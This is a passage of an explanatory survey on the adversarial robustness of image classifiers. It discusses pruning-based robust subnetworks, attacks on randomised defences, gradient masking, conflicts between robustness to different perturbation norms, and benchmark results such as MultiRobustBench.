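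Deleting weights can replace training because a large network offers so many combinations of weights to keep. Suppose an input reaches an output along four parallel paths with the random weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and −0.4. Keeping the first two gives a total weight of 0.2, keeping the first and third gives 1.2, and keeping the first three gives 0.5. Four paths allow 16 combinations, and twenty allow about a million. Choosing which paths to keep is therefore a way to set the total weight, and different choices can produce fragile or robust networks.

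In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) used this method to look for robust networks. The term "scratch ticket" refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that can be trained successfully by itself. A scratch ticket needs no training after it is selected. For each batch, they ran seven steps of PGD against the current subnetwork and updated the scores to lower the loss on the altered images.

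On CIFAR-10, one subnetwork kept 20% of the weights of an untrained ResNet-18. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.08 percentage points below that of the full network after adversarial training. A subnetwork with 10% of a larger network's weights reached 51.39%. Subnetworks that kept more than about 60% of the weights had poor accuracy because they were still too similar to the original random network.

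They compared subnetworks of two larger designs with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

| Network | Weights, millions | Clean, budget 2/255 | Robust, budget 2/255 | Clean, budget 4/255 | Robust, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 11.17 | 56.25% | 37.09% | 50.41% | 25.46% |
| 40% of a random ResNet-50 | 9.41 | 53.84% | 35.24% | 46.36% | 21.99% |
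| 25% of a random ResNet-101 | 10.62 | 60.56% | 40.65% | 54.84% | 26.68% |

The last network was more robust than ResNet-18 and had slightly fewer weights. But it was also much deeper, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of the design. An adversarially trained ResNet-101 with the same number of weights would have been a better control.

Later tests gave lower figures. In the benchmark, scratch tickets from ResNet-18 had between 14.3% and 16.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Piras and colleagues warn that their rerun fell about 15 points short of the original results. Their rerun in *S2AP* was more successful for ResNet-18, with 32.7% to 34.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.4% for the adversarially trained network. For VGG-16 they got only 11.0% to 14.5%, barely better than guessing.

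The gap of about 15 points is far larger than the 2.08 points in the original study. The stronger attack probably explains some of the difference, and the short search, only 20 passes through the data, may explain more. Even so, 35% is far more than an ordinarily trained network achieves at this budget, so robust subnetworks of random weights exist.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) simplified the weights further in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*. They fixed every weight at +1 or −1 and used adversarial examples to choose which ones to keep. They report that the resulting networks were more robust than earlier robust networks with binary weights.

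### Where the robustness comes from

Fu and colleagues correctly conclude that robustness doesn't require adversarial training of the weights, but their search adversarially trains the mask. It generates adversarial examples with PGD, computes the loss on them, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the scores. When they used the weaker FGSM in the search, the subnetworks were less robust. The adversarial examples used in the search therefore contribute to the subnetworks' robustness, as they do in ordinary adversarial training.

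Selection is not gradient-free training either. A gradient decides which weights stay, even though no gradient changes their values.

An experiment in *HYDRA* gives the most direct evidence that deleting weights can create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues started with a normally trained VGG-16 that had 95.0% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy at 8/255. They learned a score for each weight using adversarial examples, then deleted half of the weights without fine-tuning the rest. The pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG-16.

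The same kind of selection also finds fairly robust networks, the scratch tickets, among random weights. Random weights haven't learned any features, robust or fragile, so it is doubtful that the ordinary network contained robust weights all along and that pruning cleared away the fragile ones. Deciding whether to keep each of several million weights gives the developer a great deal of freedom, and the adversarial examples guide those decisions.

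When Merkle and colleagues pruned the same kind of ordinary network without adversarial examples, they could remove half of its weights with almost no effect on its robustness. Pruning with adversarial examples removed the same number of weights, so removal alone can't explain the 43.5%.

### Switching between subnetworks at random

Fu and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples made on one scratch ticket often failed on another of a different sparsity, even though both came from the same random network. They proposed switching between several tickets at random, so that an attacker doesn't know which one will classify the image. The defender has to store only one set of random weights and a mask for each ticket.

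Poor transfer between subnetworks makes this defence look stronger than it may be. Suppose two subnetworks have the scores

s₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.4  and  s₂ = x₁ + x₃ − 0.4

and the input is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so both scores are 0.2. With ε = 0.15, FGSM on the first subnetwork lowers x₁ and x₂ and ignores x₃. The scores become −0.1 and 0.05, which fools the first subnetwork but not the second. An attack on the second has the opposite result. An attacker who averages the two gradients lowers all three inputs, which makes both scores −0.1 and fools the defence whichever subnetwork it picks.

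This is a small-scale EOT attack. An attacker who knows all the masks doesn't need to sample them at random, because they can compute every subnetwork's gradient and take the exact average. With eight masks, each PGD step takes eight gradient computations, which most attackers can manage. An attack on the whole ensemble succeeded against Xue's search-trained ReLU networks, even though they resisted one another's adversarial examples.

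The scratch tickets should resist attack better than that, because each one is partly robust on its own. The gain from switching between them is how much more robust the switching network is than the individual tickets when the attacker optimises against all of them. An attack on one randomly chosen ticket can't measure this gain.

### Suppressing small variations in activations

MeanSparse removes variation in the activations and leaves all the weights in place. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add it to an adversarially trained network without retraining. For each channel, meaning the outputs of one filter, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The network then replaces an activation a by

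μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and leaves it unchanged otherwise

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, every activation between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1. Moving an activation from 1.02 to 1.08 therefore leaves the output unchanged, but moving it from 1.09 to 1.11 changes the output from 1 to 1.11, so the operation blocks some small changes and enlarges others.

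Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to the most robust CIFAR-10 network then available and reported that its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, the top figure in Bunzel's comparison. The original network was already robust because of adversarial training, and MeanSparse added a modest gain.

The operation could also mask the gradient, because its derivative is zero between 0.9 and 1.1. AutoAttack's Square Attack avoids this problem, but it is usually weaker than a good white-box attack. A gain of 1.57 points could disappear if the other attacks improved slightly. An adaptive attacker would use BPDA and also try adversarial examples from the network without MeanSparse, since gradients from the unmodified network eventually broke stochastic activation pruning.

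## Robustness to one type of perturbation and not another

Adversarial training and adversarial pruning both prepare a network for one specified set of changes to its input, such as every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value. An attacker can go outside that set by rotating the image, shifting its colours or completely rewriting a few pixels, and the network may have no defence against these changes.

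A network can be truly robust to one type of perturbation, so that no known search often succeeds, and still fail against another type. This differs from gradient masking, where another search would find adversarial examples of the permitted type and size. The sign-symmetry networks, for example, lost their advantage once attackers used only the labels. A claim that a network resists a "family" of attacks could refer to either a search method or a type of perturbation. Researchers detect masking by changing the search method while keeping the permitted type and size of perturbation fixed. To find out how far real robustness extends, they change the type of perturbation and use the strongest attack they have for each.

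### What each norm permits

If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the L∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), the perturbation has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, about 3.5 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget could change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit.

Two other common measures are the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and the L0 measure, which counts the changed pixels regardless of the size of each change. The table gives the size of three changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

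| Change | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on all 3,072 values | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | L∞ budget of 8/255 |
| 0.5 on one value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L2 budget of 0.5, L1 budget of 12 |
| 12 values from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | L1 budget of 12 |

### The MNIST network that four pixels could fool

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested how far the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network extended beyond the L∞ changes of up to 0.3 it was trained on. They ran many attacks under three measures of perturbation size and kept the most successful one for each image.

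They also proposed a different kind of classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which has a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each model for the picture closest to the input and picks the digit whose model fits the input best. A binary version first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

| Network | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
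| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Adversarial training made the network less robust to changes in a few pixels. An attacker typically had to change nine pixels to fool the ordinary network but only four to fool the adversarially trained one.

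Rounding pixels to 0 or 1 is a defence that can help under one norm and hurt under another. If an L∞ attacker raises a background pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding sets it back to 0. But with rounding, an attacker can flip a pixel by moving it only 0.5 instead of 1. An L2 budget of 1.5 is therefore enough to flip nine pixels (1.5²/0.5²) instead of two, and the network with rounded inputs does slightly worse than the ordinary one under L2.

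The ranking also depends on the budget. At an L∞ budget of 0.35 instead of 0.3, the binary ABS model would have been clearly more robust than the adversarially trained network. The ABS figures are less certain than the others because the model's internal search prevents an attacker from computing its gradient directly. Schott and colleagues used estimated gradients, label-only attacks and an attack designed for the model, but acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The model also scaled badly, reaching only 54% clean accuracy in a preliminary CIFAR-10 test.

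### Robust under one norm and masked under another

The adversarially trained MNIST network also masks its gradient, but only for some types of perturbation. With L2 perturbations limited to 1.5, an iterative gradient-based attack left it with 88% accuracy, while the label-only Boundary Attack left it with 37%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced a network's robustness to L∞ but not L2 perturbations to its first layer, where a few filters compute a multiple of max(0, x − 0.3) for each pixel x. For a background pixel, which has the value 0, the output is 0 and stays 0 even if an L∞ attacker raises the pixel to 0.3, so the L∞ robustness is real. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise four pixels to 1, which makes the filter respond strongly. But the filter's slope at x = 0 is zero, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels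 to raise.

Their L∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD but only 14.0% under Boundary Attack. Anyone who had run only gradient-based attacks would have concluded that L∞ training also protected against L2 perturbations.

### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in one simple setting no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

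Take d = 10,000 and α = 3, which gives η = 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the sum of all of them has a mean of +300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. The two attackers have opposite strengths:

- With an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.06, an attacker can shift the sum of the weak features by 600, which makes them look like those of the other class. The same budget hardly changes the strong feature.
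- With an L1 budget of 2, an attacker can reverse the strong feature, from +1 to −1 or the other way round. Spent on the weak features, the same budget shifts their sum by only 2.

A classifier could resist the L∞ attacker by using only the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by using only the weak ones. The theorem states that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks.

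The proof compares two altered inputs. If the L∞ attacker alters an input from class +1, the strong feature still fits class +1 but the weak ones now fit class −1. If the L1 attacker alters an input from class −1, the strong feature now fits class +1 and the weak ones still fit class −1. The two altered inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, the same total as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

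A second theorem gives nearly the same result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature away from the input position where the classifier uses it. Both theorems suggest that a feature is robust or fragile only relative to a set of permitted changes. But they apply to an artificial distribution and to budgets just large enough to reverse the features. Tramèr and Boneh caution that results for such simple distributions don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

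### Training against several types at once

One remedy is to include every type of perturbation in adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh generated an adversarial example of each type for every training image, then trained either on all of them or only on the one with the highest loss for each image. The computation needed to generate the examples grows in proportion to the number of types.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack of both types failed on it.

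| Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, all examples | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, highest loss only | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If one network could match the networks specialized for each type of perturbation, its worst-case accuracy could reach 66.2%. The best network reached 61.1%, so resisting both types lowered worst-case accuracy by about five points.

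Training on all three types of change lowered accuracy much more on MNIST. Networks trained separately on L∞, L1 and L2 changes had 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against their own type, while the best network trained on all three had a worst-case accuracy of 52.4%. It had learned the same thresholds as the L∞-trained network. These thresholds stopped the gradient-based attacks used in training from finding L1 and L2 adversarial examples, so training had rewarded the network for gradient masking.

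Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the perturbation types in a single attack. At each step of PGD, they compute one step for each norm, bring each result back within that norm's budget, and continue from the result with the highest loss. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

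| Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, highest loss only | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, all examples | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, combined steps | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

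The last network was less than three points less accurate than the specialist under L∞, and its worst-case accuracy was three times as high. The L1-trained network failed even under L1, because training had made it robust to the PGD attack it was trained on but not to label-only attacks.

On MNIST, the combined steps raised worst-case accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for training on the highest loss only. The real improvement is probably smaller, because Tramèr and Boneh had reached 52.4% with the older method at the same budgets, although with a different set of attacks. But the new method was easier to tune. About 40% of the settings Maini and colleagues tried for it gave more than 50% worst-case accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for the older method gave more than 40%. They used 1,000 test images and did not run AutoAttack, so the accuracies may be somewhat too high.

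A network that resists each type of perturbation separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ noise and against small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker rotation with weaker L∞ noise. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

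Mixing L∞ and L1 changes helped the attacker less, with accuracy falling from 61.1% to 58.0%. In a linear classifier, it can't help at all. If the full L∞ attack lowers the score by 0.3 and the full L1 attack lowers it by 0.2, half of each lowers it by 0.25, which is less than L∞ alone. The effects of rotations don't add up in this way, because rotating an image changes which weight each pixel is multiplied by.

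### Perturbations outside the training set

Developers can only train a network on types of perturbation that someone has already thought of. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured how well existing defences work against other types. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. Besides L1, L2 and L∞ changes, the types included small shifts in pixel positions, elastic stretching, colour changes, two attacks that alter an image's JPEG compression, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. None of the networks had been trained on all nine types.

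Some attacks are harder for every network, so the benchmark scores a network by dividing its accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a reference network trained specifically against that attack, and multiplying by 100. The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case score, which uses only the attack with the lowest ratio, was 3.30.

These two scores can differ so much because one bad result barely affects an average. A network that scores 68 on 179 attacks and 3 on the 180th has an average of 67.6 and a worst case of 3. An attacker can choose which attack to use, so the worst case matters more for security.

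A worst-case score of 3.30 means that some attack reduced the network's accuracy to 3.3% or less. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get 10% under every attack and top the worst-case ranking, so every defence did worse than this against at least one attack. The benchmark excluded networks with random outputs or zero gradients, which makes gradient masking a less likely reason for the high scores under other attacks.

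Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The highest average score was 38.48 against elastic stretching and 50.35 against shifts in pixel positions. As training continued, the average score rose but the overall worst-case score fell. Elastic stretching alone explains the fall, because the worst-case score for every other type rose.

The usual ways of improving robustness didn't close the gap. Adding a million synthetic training images raised a ResNet-18's average score to 69.14 but left its worst-case score about the same. Larger networks often do better against the type of perturbation they were trained on, but they generally did worse than smaller ones across all the types. Dai and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit to the perturbations used in training.

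The gap seems to remain in newer networks. Talluri reports that leading networks on the RobustBench leaderboard have a gap of 23.5 percentage points between their average and worst-case robustness across several norms and other types of perturbation. This figure is measured differently from the benchmark's ratios and comes from a single-author preprint, so it needs confirmation.

### Adding new attacks over time

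Developers who can't foresee every type of perturbation could update a network whenever a new type appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, first train a network on one known attack for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tune it for ten passes each time researchers discover another. However, fine-tuning only on the new attack makes the network less robust to the old ones.

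Their remedy follows from a limit on how far the losses under two attacks can differ. With h(x) for the network's scores on image x, they prove that, with high probability,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖ + max ‖h(x₂) − h(x)‖ ] + D

L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under the two attacks, and x₁ and x₂ range over the images each attacker may produce. M measures how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and D corrects for estimating the average from a limited number of images. If neither attack can change the scores much, both losses stay close to the loss on clean images and therefore close to each other.

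The developer therefore adds a penalty during training and fine-tuning for the most that an attack can change the scores. In a sequence with L2 changes, pixel shifts and colour changes, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy by 5.48%. A penalty based on random noise, which takes less compute, helped the first stage of training but didn't prevent forgetting during fine-tuning.

The bound is less reassuring about undiscovered attacks. It includes the movement caused by both the known attack and the new one, but a developer can penalise only the movement caused by the known attack. The penalty helps against the new attack only if a network that is insensitive to the known attack also tends to be insensitive to the new one. Dai and colleagues found such a benefit for pixel shifts after training on L2 changes, but it may not hold for every new attack.

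Their definition of success allows for this. A network's loss may rise for a limited time after someone discovers an attack, but must then fall again. This is more realistic than aiming to resist every attack in advance, but it gives attackers time to use each new method.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate rules out gradient masking for the changes it covers, but it guarantees nothing about other changes. The classifier with w = (2, −1.5) gives the input (0.8, 0.2) a score of 1.3, so no L∞ change below 1.3/3.5 ≈ 0.37 can flip its class. But swapping the two values, which is like moving the contents of a two-pixel picture, gives (0.2, 0.8) and a score of −0.8. The certificate is still correct, because the swap changes each value by 0.6, which is more than it covers.

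A robustness certificate for one norm gives only limited guarantees for another. On a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate for L2 changes of up to 0.5 also covers every L∞ change of up to 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255. A certificate for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 0.031, because an attacker could put a larger L2 change into a single value. The same limit applies to the certified accuracy of the pruned networks.

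The ABS model shows that a good bound under one norm may imply little about robustness under another. Schott and colleagues estimated that an attacker needs an L2 change of at least 0.69 on average to fool the model, compared with a guarantee of 0.48 for an earlier method. With 784 pixels, an L2 bound of 0.69 covers L∞ changes only up to 0.025, so it is compatible with the model's 8% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The bound is an estimate because it depends on a search inside the model having found the best possible match.

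Researchers can extend a proof of robustness to more types of perturbation. Maini and colleagues mention a defence by Croce and Hein that gives guarantees for all norms from L1 to L∞. Tramèr and Boneh expect that certifying several types will further weaken the guarantees, which were already much weaker than the accuracies measured with attacks.

### When a narrow defence is enough

Robustness to one type of perturbation can carry over to another. Maini and colleagues' L∞-trained network had 57.3% accuracy against L2 changes, close to the 61.6% of a network trained against L2 changes. In *MultiRobustBench*, a network trained only on L2 changes came second in the average ranking, although its training covered less than 3% of the attacks. But a developer can't assume that robustness will carry over, since Maini and colleagues' L∞-trained network had only 16.0% accuracy against L1 changes.

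A narrow defence may also be the better choice if the threat is known. If an attacker can do nothing except alter every reading from a sensor by a small fixed amount, the operator needs only L∞ robustness, and training against rotations as well would probably reduce it. Tramèr and Boneh consider it somewhat unfair to say that Mądry and colleagues' network overfits, because it does what it was trained to do.

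A defender who can recognise the type of attack might combine networks that are each trained against one type. The rotations in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests left black pixels at the edges, so a program could send images with black edges to a rotation-trained network and all others to an L∞-trained one. By their figures, this would give an average accuracy of about 77% over the two types, compared with 73.0% for the best single network. But an attacker could rotate an image slightly and then add L∞ noise. The program would send that image to the rotation-trained network, which had 0.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks.
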